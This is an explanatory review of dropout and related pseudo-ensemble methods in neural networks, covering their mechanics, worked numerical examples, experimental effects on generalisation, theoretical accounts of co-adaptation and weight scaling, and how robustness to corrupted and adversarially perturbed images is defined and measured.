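# Dropout and other pseudo-ensembles: their effect on generalisation and on robustness to perturbed inputs

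## What dropout is, and what counts as generalisation and robustness

Dropout is a method of training neural networks that switches off a random selection of the network's units for each training example. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced it as a way to lower a network's error on new data. Each random selection leaves a smaller network, and all the smaller networks share one set of weights, so dropout amounts to training an enormous family of networks at once. *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles* (Bachman, Alsharif and Precup, 2014) called such families pseudo-ensembles. A network that keeps working when half of its units are missing might also cope with damaged inputs, and researchers have tested this idea on noisy images, incomplete images and images that an attacker has deliberately altered.

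### How a layered network computes, and how it overfits

A network of this kind takes in a list of numbers. For example, a 28 × 28 greyscale picture of a handwritten digit from the widely used MNIST data set becomes 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The numbers pass through a series of layers, each made of many units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. With inputs y, weights w and bias b, the total is z = w·y + b. The unit then applies a fixed function f and passes on the result, f(z), which is called its activation. A common choice of f is the rectified linear function, which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. For classification, the last layer has one unit per class, and a function called softmax turns their totals into probabilities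 that add up to one.

Training sets the weights. The program runs an example forward through the layers, uses a loss function to measure how far the output is from the correct answer, and then works backward to find how the loss would change with each weight (backpropagation). It shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, usually after averaging these rates of change over a small batch of examples. The program repeats this process over the whole training set many times.

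Hinton and colleagues point out that when labelled data are scarce, a large network can fit its training set almost perfectly with many different settings of the weights, and almost all of these do worse on held-out test data. This is overfitting, and methods that reduce it are called regularisation. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) attributes overfitting to sampling noise, because a small training set contains accidental regularities that new data do not share. Hinton and colleagues were also concerned with a more specific cause, which they called co-adaptation. A unit may become useful only in combination with several specific other units, and such combinations tend to fail on new examples.

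### Averaging several models

Training several models and combining their outputs is a remedy for overfitting that predates dropout. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) describes a way to do this, called bagging, with a single training set. Each model is trained on N examples drawn at random with replacement from the original N, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. Bagging then averages the models' outputs for numerical predictions and takes a majority vote for classification. With 50 decision trees per data set, the vote made between 6% and 77% fewer errors than a single tree. Breiman found that bagging helps unstable methods, such as decision trees and neural networks, where a small change in the training data produces a very different model. It can make results slightly worse with stable methods.

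The textbook chapter *Regularization for Deep Learning* gives the arithmetic. Suppose that k models each make errors with mean zero and variance v, and that the errors of any two models have covariance c. The expected squared error of their average is then

v/k + (k − 1)c/k.

An ensemble of ten models with v = 1 has an expected squared error of 0.1 if the models' errors are uncorrelated (c = 0), 0.55 if c = 0.5, and 1, the same as a single model, if their errors are identical (c = 1).

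For squared error, Krogh and Vedelsby proved in 1994 that the error of the average prediction exactly equals the average error of the members minus the spread of the members around their average. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) derived related formulas for a range of other losses in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*. They found no such simple subtraction for the misclassification rate, where the effect of disagreement depends on the distribution of the true labels.

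An independent ensemble consists of several networks that are trained separately and share no weights. It takes a lot of computation, because every network has to be trained and then run for each prediction. People commonly use five to ten networks, and larger ensembles soon become unwieldy.

### The dropout procedure

Dropout gets a far larger collection of networks out of one training run. For each training example the program does the following:

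1. It draws a random 1 or 0 for every input and hidden unit, independently, with probability p of drawing a 1. This list of ones and zeros is the mask.
2. It runs the example forward through the network and multiplies each activation by its entry in the mask. Units with a 0 contribute nothing to the next layer, which leaves a thinned network.
3. It computes the loss and runs the backward pass through the same thinned network. Weights attached to a dropped unit receive a gradient of zero from this example.
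4. It averages the gradients over the batch and updates the shared weights. The next example gets a new mask.

The retention probability is p, and the dropout rate is 1 − p. Typically, p is 0.5 for hidden units and 0.8 for inputs.

Prediction normally uses the whole network. With p = 0.5, about twice as many units are active as during training, so the total input to each unit in the next layer would be about twice as large. Srivastava and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each unit's outgoing weights by p at prediction time, which is called weight scaling. They also describe a second convention, which divides the surviving activations by p during training and leaves the trained weights alone. The two are equivalent if the learning rate and starting weights are adjusted to match. Current software often follows the second convention, including the *Dropout* module in the machine-learning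 library PyTorch, which does nothing at prediction time. Its p is the probability of dropping a unit rather than keeping it, so it multiplies the surviving activations by 1/(1 − p) during training.

Take a single unit with three inputs. The incoming activations are 3, 1 and 2, the weights are 2, 2 and −2, and there is no bias, so with nothing dropped the total is 6 + 2 − 4 = 4. With p = 0.5 there are eight equally likely masks:

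| Inputs kept | Total in training | Total if kept activations are divided by p |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| first | 6 | 12 |
| second | 2 | 4 |
| third | −4 | −8 |
| first and second | 8 | 16 |
| first and third | 2 | 4 |
| second and third | −2 | −4 |
| all three | 4 | 8 |
| average | 2 | 4 |

Halving the weights at prediction time gives 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, the average of the middle column. Under the second convention the weights stay as they are, and the total of 4 equals the average of the right-hand column. This match holds for the total but not for the unit's output after the rectified linear function. With that function, the eight outputs are 0, 6, 2, 0, 8, 2, 0 and 4, which average 2.75, while the unit with halved weights gives 2. In a deep network, weight scaling therefore only approximates the average over all masks. Monte Carlo dropout estimates that average more directly, by keeping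 the random masks on at prediction time and averaging the outputs of several passes.

Three inputs give eight masks, and in general a network with n droppable units has 2^n sub-networks. One of the networks that Hinton and colleagues trained on MNIST had 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 800 units, which makes 2,384 droppable units and more than 10^717 sub-networks. Training ran for 3,000 passes through 60,000 images, or 180 million presentations, so at most 180 million sub-networks were trained directly. The rest have usable weights only because they share weights with the sub-networks that were trained. In bagging, by contrast, every model trains to completion on its own data.

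### Pseudo-ensembles

Bachman and colleagues generalise this arrangement. They start from a parent model f with weights θ and a noise process that produces random values ξ. Each ξ turns the parent into a child model, f(x; ξ), and the pseudo-ensemble is the collection of all the children. In dropout, the parent is the full network, ξ is a mask and each child is a sub-network. The noise can take almost any form, as long as drawing ξ and applying it to the parent takes a reasonable amount of computation.

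Training looks for the weights θ that minimise

E[ L( f(x; ξ), y ) ],

where x is an input, y its correct answer, L the loss, and E an average over both the data and the noise. The loss applies to each child's output separately, and the averaging comes afterwards. Training does not minimise L( E[f(x; ξ)], y ), the loss of the children's average output.

The difference can be large. Suppose the correct total for the three-input unit is 2 and the loss is squared error. The eight totals in the middle column average 2, so the average prediction has a loss of 0, while the eight separate losses average 14. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, all of that 14 comes from disagreement among the children, so dropout training under squared error lowers its objective partly by making the children agree. Someone building an independent ensemble usually wants the members to disagree, because differing errors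 cancel out. Bachman and colleagues add that shared weights already tend to correlate the children's behaviour, and they designed a training penalty that reduces the disagreement directly.

Noise on the input is a special case of noise inside the model, because the input can be treated as the activations of an extra first layer that only copies it. Dropping 20% of the pixels during training, as Hinton's group did on MNIST, therefore fits the definition of a pseudo-ensemble.

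Other kinds of noise give other pseudo-ensembles. DropConnect randomly deletes individual weights rather than units. Stochastic depth randomly skips whole layers during training. Gaussian noise on activations multiplies each activation by a random number with mean 1. If its variance is (1 − p)/p, it matches the mean and variance of dropout's noise, and Srivastava and colleagues measured an MNIST error of 0.95% with it, against 1.08% for ordinary dropout. Weight noise adds random numbers to the parameters, and Bachman and colleagues used it as one of two kinds of noise to improve a sentence-sentiment classifier.

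### Generalisation, corruption robustness and adversarial robustness

Generalisation is accuracy on new data drawn from the same distribution as the training data (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., data). Researchers usually estimate it on a test set not used in training.

Corruption robustness is accuracy on inputs that are noisy, degraded or partly missing, where no attacker has chosen the damage. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines it as a classifier's average accuracy over a set of corruptions, weighted by roughly how often each occurs in the real world. The paper's benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of damage to ordinary photographs at five levels of severity, including sensor noise, motion blur, fog and heavy image compression.

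Adversarial robustness is a classifier's accuracy under worst-case changes to its inputs. An attacker may add to each input x any change δ up to a stated size ε, and the classifier counts as correct on x only if it gives the right label for every permitted δ. Checking every δ is rarely possible, so researchers normally run an attack, which searches for a harmful δ, and report the accuracy that remains. A weak attack misses harmful changes and so makes a model look more robust than it is.

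The result also depends on what the attacker knows. *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks* (2020) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker can observe the model's weights, activations and gradients. If the model makes random choices at prediction time, a white-box attacker knows how the defence works but cannot see the random draws in advance. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, or prepares the attack on a different model, hoping it will also work on the target.

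Dropout is an average-case method because its objective is an average over random masks. Bachman and colleagues point to a distinction in the older optimisation literature between stochastic programming, which seeks good average performance over known noise, and robust optimisation, which seeks the best worst case. A few earlier researchers took the worst-case approach, training models without hidden layers against an opponent who chose which units to delete, up to a fixed number.

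### How large a change the attacker may make

The size of a change to an input is commonly measured in three ways, illustrated here with an image of 28 × 28 pixels whose values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The l-infinity size is the largest change to any single pixel. A limit of 0.1 lets an attacker alter all 784 pixels by up to 0.1 each, which looks like faint grain over the whole picture. The l2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit of 2.8 allows the same grain, since 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, but the attacker could instead turn seven black pixels white. The l0 size is the number of pixels changed, by any amount. With a limit of 10, the attacker can turn ten black pixels white but must leave the other 774 unchanged.

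If the limit on perturbation size is too large, the correct label may change. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) includes a pair of digit images, a 3 and a 7, that differ in only 63 pixels and lie 4.86 apart in l2. An l2 limit of 5 would let an attacker turn one into the other, and a classifier that changed its answer would be right. The largest difference at any one pixel is 1.0, so an l-infinity limit of 0.3 excludes this change. It still permits shifting every pixel by 0.3, a change with an l2 size of 8.4.

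Robustness under one measure is weak evidence of robustness under another. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019) compared several networks under l0 and l-infinity attacks and found that they behaved differently under the two. Robustness also depends on how large a perturbation is allowed. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), one classifier of small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set is right on 92% of unaltered images, but its accuracy falls to 80% at an l-infinity limit of 2/255 (two steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale), 67% at 4/255 and 43% at 8/255.

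### Why success on one outcome does not imply success on another

Better generalisation need not bring a matching gain in robustness to corrupted inputs. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared image classifiers from AlexNet (2012) to the later ResNet family. Error on clean images fell from 43.5% for AlexNet to 23.9% for ResNet-50. Total error on corrupted images also fell, but the additional error caused by corruption hardly changed.

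Robustness to common corruptions gives little protection against an attacker. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, trained networks on a five-class subset of ImageNet and scored each by its accuracy on altered images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. Training on ten kinds of common corruption raised the average score for such corruptions from 0.85 to 0.97. Under a simple white-box attack, the score was 0.02 with or without that training. An attacker searches for the small changes that defeat a network, which random corruption almost never produces.

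The evidence is mixed on whether adversarial robustness carries over to common damage. Adversarial training, or training on inputs altered to raise the model's loss, lifted the white-box score in the same experiments from 0.02 to 0.62 and left the average score for common damage at 0.85. Laugros and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. However, their detailed figures suggest that the effect depends on the type of damage. In a network trained against a stronger, multi-step attack, scores rose from 0.81 to 0.95 for Gaussian noise and from 0.78 to 0.94 for blur, but fell for lowered contrast and shifted images, so the average stayed the same because gains and losses cancelled out. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that one adversarial defence, which attackers had already defeated, made networks considerably more stable under common perturbations.

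Adversarial training can also make generalisation worse. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares defended CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones. Under attacks with an l-infinity limit of 8/255, the defended models are 27% to 64% accurate. On clean images they are 82% to 94% accurate, compared with 99.44% for the undefended reference model. Defended models are still substantially less accurate on clean images than undefended models with the same architecture.

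## The first dropout experiments: fewer errors on new data

In 2012, Hinton and colleagues at the University of Toronto reported the first measurements of dropout's effect on ordinary test sets. Srivastava and colleagues, from the same group, added more in 2014. Dropout lowered the error on every task the group tried, but in some comparisons dropout was not the only change.

### Handwritten digits

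The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so 100 mistakes is an error rate of 1%. Before dropout, the best published result for an ordinary layered network was 160 mistakes, excluding networks that used extra training images, built-in knowledge of image geometry or pretraining on unlabelled images. Dropping half of the hidden units reduced the count to about 130, and dropping 20% of the pixels as well reduced it to about 110.

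Srivastava and colleagues went on to change the type of unit, the control on the weights and the size of the network:

| Network | Hidden layers | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout, logistic units | 2 of 800 units | 1.60% |
| Dropout, logistic units | 3 of 1,024 | 1.35% |
| Dropout, rectified linear units | 3 of 1,024 | 1.25% |
| Dropout, rectified linear units, max-norm limit | 3 of 1,024 | 1.06% |
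| Dropout, rectified linear units, max-norm limit | 2 of 8,192 | 0.95% |

Logistic units map their total input to a value between 0 and 1. The max-norm limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared weights entering each unit. Whenever an update pushes this value over the cap, the program scales the weights back down, so training can start with very large weight changes without the weights growing out of control. The largest network has more than 65 million weights, over 1,000 for each training image.

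The drop from 1.60% to 1.35% does not isolate the effect of dropout, because the 1.60% network, which Simard and colleagues trained in 2003, was smaller than the dropout network. Srivastava and colleagues ran a more careful comparison, in which every network had the same three hidden layers of 1,024, 1,024 and 2,048 rectified linear units. They tuned each method's settings on held-out training images. One alternative to the max-norm limit was an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of all squared weights to the loss.

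| Control on the weights | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | 1.62% | 1.25% |
| Max-norm limit | 1.35% | 1.05% |

Dropout removed 37 mistakes in the first row and 30 in the second. When the group trained a similar dropout network from ten different random starting points, the error varied by only about 0.04 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Replacing the L2 penalty with the max-norm limit removed 27 mistakes without dropout, nearly as many as dropout removed.

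Dropout also helped networks that had already learned features from unlabelled images. Hinton and colleagues pretrained one such network five times. It then made 88 to 103 mistakes after ordinary training on the labels, and 77 to 83 after training with dropout.

### Speech, photographs and news articles

The 2012 experiments covered four other data sets, including TIMIT, which contains recordings of 630 people reading sentences. The task there is to identify the basic speech sounds, or phones. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 categories, and the Reuters task is to sort news articles into 50 topics.

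| Task | Error without dropout | Error with dropout | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT (phones) | 22.7% | 19.7% | Learning rate ten times higher with dropout |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.6% | 15.6% | An extra layer with dropout |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 48.6% | 42.4% | Two extra layers with dropout |
| Reuters (news articles) | 31.05% | 29.62% | Nothing reported |

The appendices of the 2012 paper describe different networks with and without dropout for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although the main text reads as if the networks were the same. On CIFAR-10, the group added a layer to the dropout network because the stronger regularisation allowed more weights. It is therefore unclear how much of the one-point gain came from dropout and how much from the extra layer.

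The ImageNet comparison probably understates how much dropout helped the larger network. That network had two extra layers of 4,096 units each, and Hinton and colleagues report that these layers made results worse without dropout, so the same network without dropout would have had an error above 48.6%. The 6.2-point gain measures the practical benefit of being able to use a larger network, rather than the effect of adding dropout to the same network.

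The choice of architecture also favoured dropout on the speech and photograph tasks, because the group tried many and kept the one that did best with dropout on held-out data. A search for the best network without dropout might have narrowed the gap. On TIMIT, for example, Srivastava and colleagues later found that dropout improved a pretrained four-layer network by three points but an eight-layer one by only about one point.

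The 2014 experiments also applied dropout to convolutional layers, which slide the same small filters across an image and so have few weights. On photographs of house numbers, the best convolutional network without dropout had an error of 3.95%. Dropout in the final, fully connected layers reduced the error to 3.02%, and dropout in every layer reduced it to 2.55%. Hinton and colleagues had expected little benefit from dropout in convolutional layers. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that dropout in the lower layers helps by feeding noisy inputs to the higher layers, which are the ones prone to overfitting.

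### The dropout rate and the amount of data

Srivastava and colleagues measured how test error on MNIST depends on p, the probability of retaining a unit. With three hidden layers of 2,048 units each, the error was roughly flat for p between 0.4 and 0.8 and rose as p approached 1, where there is almost no dropout. It also rose sharply for small p, reaching 2.7% at p = 0.1, where only about 205 units per layer remain active. The training error was high there too, so the network was underfitting, meaning it failed to learn even the examples it had seen.

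Part of that failure came from having too few active units. In another experiment, the group enlarged the layers as p fell, which kept the average number of active units the same. The error at p = 0.1 was then 1.7%. The best value of p was near 0.6, and the usual 0.5 was almost as good. As a rule of thumb, the group suggests that if a layer works best with n units without dropout, the same layer with dropout needs at least n/p units.

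They also trained one architecture on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 MNIST images. With 100 or 500 images, dropout gave no improvement, because the network had enough weights to memorise the images despite the noise. With more data, the gain from dropout grew up to a point and then shrank. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that each combination of network and dropout rate has a range of data sizes where dropout works best. With less data the network overfits even with dropout, and with more data overfitting is no longer much of a problem. They attribute the modest gain on Reuters to its large training set of about 200,000 articles.

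Srivastava and colleagues report that training with dropout takes two to three times as long, because each update comes from a different thinned network and the updates partly cancel out. Training on ImageNet took about four days with dropout and two without.

### Co-adaptation

The Toronto group argues that dropout produces these gains by preventing co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only alongside particular other units. Ordinary training encourages co-adaptation because it adjusts each weight to suit what the other units are currently doing, so a unit can end up correcting the mistakes of a few others.

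Dropout makes these combinations of units unreliable. With p = 0.5, five particular units are all present for only 1 training example in 32, and fifty particular units for about 1 in 10^15. Each unit is trained alongside many different sets of units, so it has to be useful with many of them. Srivastava and colleagues compare this to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause trouble than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts.

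Their main evidence is what individual units respond to. They trained two networks to reproduce MNIST images, one with dropout and one without, each with a single layer of 256 hidden units. The weights into a single unit looked meaningless on their own in the network trained without dropout, while units trained with dropout seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots. Hinton and colleagues had seen similar strokes in the first layer of a digit classifier. Dropout also reduced the average activation from about 2.0 to about 0.7, and few units were strongly active for any one image.

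This evidence is suggestive at best. The group judged the patterns by eye and did not measure how far units depended on each other. The two networks that reproduced images also had similar test errors, so in this experiment the cleaner features came with no gain in generalisation. Other explanations for dropout's success include averaging over many sub-networks and a hidden penalty on large weights, and the cleaner features do not show which explanation is right.

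### Negative weights where none seem necessary

Helmbold and Long (2017), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, proved that dropout can encourage units to depend on each other. Their task has only two training examples, one with all inputs 0 and correct answer 0, and one with all inputs 1 and correct answer 1. A network can solve it without negative weights by averaging its inputs. Yet with two inputs or more than 18, and with wide enough hidden layers, every setting of the weights that minimises the expected squared error under dropout has at least one negative weight.

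The reason is that dropout makes the sum vary. Suppose that there are two inputs, both equal to 1, and that p = 0.5, so kept inputs are doubled. A plain sum is 4 if both survive and 2 if only one does. Now let one hidden unit copy the first input, and let another compute the second input minus the first, with negative results set to zero:

| Inputs kept | Plain sum | First unit | Second unit | Total of the two units |
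|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| first only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| second only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is now the same whenever at least one input survives, so the next layer can turn it into the right answer. Using many copies of this pair of units averages out the effect of dropping hidden units. As the layers become very wide, the expected loss of this design approaches 0.1, while networks without negative weights have an expected loss of at least 0.125. The relative gap is far larger with 64 inputs, where the loss approaches about 3 × 10^−20 with negative weights and is at least 1/2,304 without them.

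The second unit in the example makes sense only alongside the first, and this dependence is arguably a co-adaptation. Helmbold and Long conclude that the relationship between dropout and co-adaptation "is not a simple one." Their theorem concerns the best possible weights, which real training may not find, so they also ran a simulation. They trained 1,000 pairs of small networks with five inputs. Both networks in a pair started with the same weights, but only one used dropout. The dropout network ended up with more negative weights in 584 pairs, fewer in 338 and the same number in 78. The experiment did not test whether the extra negative weights hurt accuracy on new data.

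More recent theory supports the Toronto explanation in a different sense. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) derives exact equations for training a network with one hidden layer when the number of inputs is very large. In the simplest case, a "student" network with two hidden units learns from examples labelled by a "teacher" network with one hidden unit, with random noise added to the labels. Each student unit learns the teacher's weights plus some error of its own. As with the members of an ensemble, these errors partly cancel if they are unrelated.

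With a retention probability of 0.68, the units made less similar errors than without dropout. Each unit also matched the teacher less closely, because it received fewer updates, but the network had a lower error on new data. The best retention probability was close to 1 when the labels had no noise, and it fell as the noise increased. Mori and Mignacco measured the dependence between units that fit the same noise, whereas Helmbold and Long studied units that compensate for each other's absence. Dropout can reduce the first kind of dependence and increase the second.

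### Where people still use dropout

Language models have mostly moved away from dropout. The Toronto group typically dropped half of the hidden units. BERT, GPT-2 and T5, language models from 2018 to 2020, used a dropout rate of 0.1, and the report on Meta's LLaMA (2023) mentions no dropout. The main reason is the amount of data. *No Train No Gain* (2023) explains that even the largest language models are typically trained on their text only once, which leaves little opportunity to memorise it. For the same reason, *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) proposes using no dropout during the first pass through the data, or epoch, and raising the rate with each further pass.

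Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested this practice directly in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. They pretrained BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words, and Pythia, which learns to predict the next word, in two sizes (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters). They used dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Some models instead had "early dropout", which stops after 35% of training and which earlier work had recommended for reducing underfitting.

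Models trained without dropout did best. They predicted held-out text more accurately, and the Pythia models were better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. After further training, the BERT models without dropout were better at answering questions about a passage and slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Early dropout was also worse than none. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a dropout rate of 0.3 hurt performance more than 0.15. The experiments support the practice of the large developers, but only on models that are small by current standards.

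Dropout can help even when a network sees each example only once. Mori and Mignacco's student network is trained this way, and dropout helps it when the labels are noisy. But that network has more units than the task requires, while a language model of this size is probably too small to capture everything in its training text.

Dropout is still used when a model sees the same examples repeatedly. Liu and colleagues turned it on for fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a specific task. They used a rate of 0.1 for two passes through the question-answering data and 0.15 for three passes through the sentence pairs.

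Dropout also remains useful for small data sets. Fernandez Sarmiento (2026), in *Dropout Universality*, trained a twelve-layer network on about 20,000 recordings of spoken commands. Using the same dropout rate in every layer reduced the test loss by 11% compared with no dropout, and concentrating dropout in the early layers reduced it by a further 12.6%. In a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, moving the same amount of dropout from the first three layers to the last three lowered accuracy from 43.1% to 39.5%. Fernandez Sarmiento attributes the difference to early noise affecting more layers.

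Early dropout helped less in vision transformers, which are image classifiers built from the same kind of layers as language models. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it raised their final accuracy by about 0.7 points over uniform dropout. All of these networks are small and trained from scratch, and they are far less accurate than the best image classifiers.

### Dropout in very large networks

Recent theory suggests that dropout works differently in very large networks. In *Dropout and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets*, Maass and Chizat (2026) studied residual networks, in which each layer adds a small correction to the signal it receives. They compared dropout with random gradient masking, which runs the full network forward and backward, then skips the weight updates for randomly chosen units and enlarges the remaining updates to compensate.

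The two methods become equivalent as the network grows because much of dropout's randomness averages out. Suppose the network has L layers of M units each. Its output is the input plus an average of L × M small contributions, and dropout multiplies each contribution by a random factor with mean 1. With enough independent factors, the average hardly changes, so the forward and backward passes are almost the same as without dropout. But the update to a unit's own weights involves only that unit's factor, so this randomness does not average out. Maass and Chizat prove that the difference between the two methods shrinks at least as fast as a constant times 1/L + 1/√(LM).

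They checked this on small networks that distinguish the digits 4 and 7. As the networks grew, the test losses of dropout and gradient masking became more similar, while the test loss of ordinary training differed from both.

The result weakens the co-adaptation account for networks of this kind. Maass and Chizat cite experiments in which gradient masking improves performance about as much as dropout, or more. But gradient masking keeps every unit present each time the network runs, so it cannot break up co-adapted units by removing some of them. It also does not bias the updates, which rules out a hidden weight penalty.

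The theorem does not cover the Toronto networks, which had only a few layers and no residual structure. It also assumes smooth layers, a particular scaling of the weights and no dropout on the first and last layers, where the noise never averages out.

The match is also weaker for stochastic depth, the variant that skips whole layers at random. All the units in a layer share one random factor, so there are only L factors to average, one per layer. Maass and Chizat estimate that the remaining difference is rarely negligible at the sizes people use.

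Researchers do not yet fully understand why skipping updates at random improves accuracy on new data. Earlier work on wide networks with one hidden layer offers a partial explanation: the units that are updated can take larger steps without making training unstable.

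## One scaled network compared with all its sub-networks

In a deep network, weight scaling only approximates the average over all the sub-networks. In *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013) compared this approximation with the exact average, using networks small enough that every sub-network could be run. They also tested whether an ensemble of sub-networks with separate weights would do as well as dropout.

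### Why halving the weights gives a geometric mean

The arithmetic mean of n probabilities is their sum divided by n, and the geometric mean is the nth root of their product. The geometric means for the different classes usually add up to less than 1, so dividing each by their sum gives a probability distribution, called the renormalised geometric mean.

For a single layer of weights with a softmax output, halving the weights gives exactly this mean. Let v be the inputs, W the weights, b the biases and μ a mask of zeros and ones. The total for class c, also called its logit, is

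z_c(μ) = Σ_i μ_i v_i W_ic + b_c.

The child with mask μ gives class c the probability exp(z_c(μ)) / Z(μ), where Z(μ) is the sum of exp(z_k(μ)) over all classes k. With p = 0.5, all masks are equally likely, and the argument runs as follows:

1. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the arithmetic mean of the logarithms. For class c it therefore equals the average of z_c(μ) minus the average of log Z(μ), taken over all masks.
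2. The average of log Z(μ) is the same for every class, so it cancels when the means are renormalised.
3. Each input is present in half of the masks, so the average of z_c(μ) is half of Σ_i v_i W_ic, plus b_c.
4. The renormalised geometric mean is therefore softmax(vᵀW/2 + b), which is the prediction of the full network with its weights halved.

A logistic output is the special case with two classes, one of which has a logit of 0. Suppose that two inputs contribute 2 and 1 to the logit and that there is no bias:

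| Inputs kept | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| both | 3 | 0.953 |
| first only | 2 | 0.881 |
| second only | 1 | 0.731 |
| neither | 0 | 0.500 |

The geometric mean of the four probabilities is 0.744, and for the opposite class it is 0.166. Normalising gives 0.744/(0.744 + 0.166) = 0.818. The network with halved weights has a logit of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which also gives 0.818. The arithmetic mean is lower, at 0.766.

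Renormalising also explains a guarantee that Hinton and colleagues gave for networks of this kind. If the children disagree at all, the scaled network gives the correct answer a higher log probability than the children do on average. In the example, the two geometric means add up to only 0.910, so renormalising raises both. If the first class is correct, the children's average loss (negative log probability) is 0.295 and the scaled network's is 0.201. The guarantee compares the scaled network only with the average child, so an ordinary network trained without dropout could still do better.

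In *Understanding Dropout* (2013), Baldi and Sadowski proved a more general result for logistic units. It holds for any retention probability, which may differ from unit to unit, as long as each weight is multiplied by the retention probability of the unit it comes from. The proof uses the fact that the odds against a logistic output, (1 − σ(x))/σ(x), equal exp(−x), so taking the geometric mean of the odds amounts to averaging x. They add that, apart from constant functions, only logistic functions have this property.

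### What a hidden layer changes

Halving the weights is still exact for a network with one hidden layer if dropout applies only to the hidden units, because their activations feed the softmax directly. It is no longer exact when dropout applies to the inputs of a nonlinear hidden layer.

Suppose two inputs contribute 2 and −2 to a rectified hidden unit. The four dropout masks on these inputs give totals of 0, 2, −2 and 0, so the unit outputs 0, 2, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. In the scaled network, which halves the weights, the total is 1 − 1 = 0 and the unit outputs 0. If this unit alone feeds a logistic output with a weight of 1, the renormalised geometric mean of the four sub-networks' predictions is 0.622, while the scaled network predicts 0.5.

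The error comes from units whose total changes sign from mask to mask. If the total is positive under every mask, the function leaves it unchanged, so the average is correct. If it is negative under every mask, the output is always zero, and the average is again correct.

Baldi and Sadowski analysed deep networks of logistic units by following the averages from layer to layer. Each layer involves three steps:

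1. The average total entering a unit is the sum of the average outputs below it, each multiplied by its weight and retention probability. This is exact.
2. The logistic function of the average total is the renormalised geometric mean of the unit's outputs. This is also exact.
3. The renormalised geometric mean stands in for the arithmetic mean of the outputs, which the next layer needs. This is the only approximation.

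They estimate the error in the third step, the arithmetic mean minus the geometric one, as V(1 − 2E)/(1 − 2V), where E is the arithmetic mean of a unit's outputs over all sub-networks and V is their variance. The error is small if the unit responds similarly under every mask or its average output is near 0.5. The formula comes from an expansion around 0.5, so it can be far off for more extreme outputs. In the example with logits 3, 2, 1 and 0, it gives a gap of 0.017, but the real gap is 0.051.

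The approximation was more accurate in a trained network. Baldi and Sadowski took an MNIST classifier with four hidden layers of 1,200 units and ran one typical input through 10,000 random masks. The formula matched the measured gaps. The difference between the scaled network's activations and the true averages grew very slowly from layer to layer, and only for active units. They suggest that dropout training helps here by leaving most units nearly inactive, which makes the totals in the next layer less variable. *The Dropout Learning Algorithm* (Baldi and Sadowski, 2014) extended the analysis to rectified units and concluded that the errors tend to cancel rather than accumulate.

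### Running every sub-network

Warde-Farley and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of ten rectified units each and a single logistic output. They applied dropout only to the 20 hidden units, with p = 0.5, so each network had 2^20 (1,048,576) equally weighted sub-networks.

The networks learned seven two-way classification tasks. Four were to tell apart pairs of MNIST digits (1 and 7, 1 and 8, 0 and 8, and 2 and 3). Two used forest survey data to tell spruce and fir from lodgepole pine, and ponderosa pine from cottonwood and willow. The last was to decide whether a point in a square lay inside a diamond, after training on only 100 points.

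For each task, the group trained 50 networks with randomly chosen training settings. They ran every test example through all the sub-networks and averaged the logits, which gives the exact geometric mean. They then compared the resulting error rate with that of the scaled network. Using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences lean consistently in one direction, they found no significant difference on any of the seven tasks at the 1% level after correcting for multiple tests.

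The group also combined the same sub-networks by arithmetic mean. The error rates of the two means rarely differed by more than 20% in relative terms, except on the diamond task. The gap never exceeded 0.75 percentage points.

These error rates depend only on which side of 0.5 each prediction falls, so predictions of 0.818 and 0.766 count as the same answer. The two means give different answers only in unusual cases, for example when one very confident child outweighs several mildly confident ones. Four children with logits of 4, −1, −1 and −1 have a geometric mean of 0.56 and an arithmetic mean of 0.45. The experiment therefore supports using the scaled network to choose a class, but it provides little evidence about how accurate the network's probabilities are.

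The networks were also shallow. Units in the second hidden layer feed the logistic output directly, so masking them causes no error, and any error must come from the first-layer masks, whose effects pass through a rectified layer. A network with many hidden layers repeats the approximation many times. With only 20 units, every mask can be run, which rules out sampling error, but the results cannot show how the approximation behaves in deeper networks or when inputs are also dropped.

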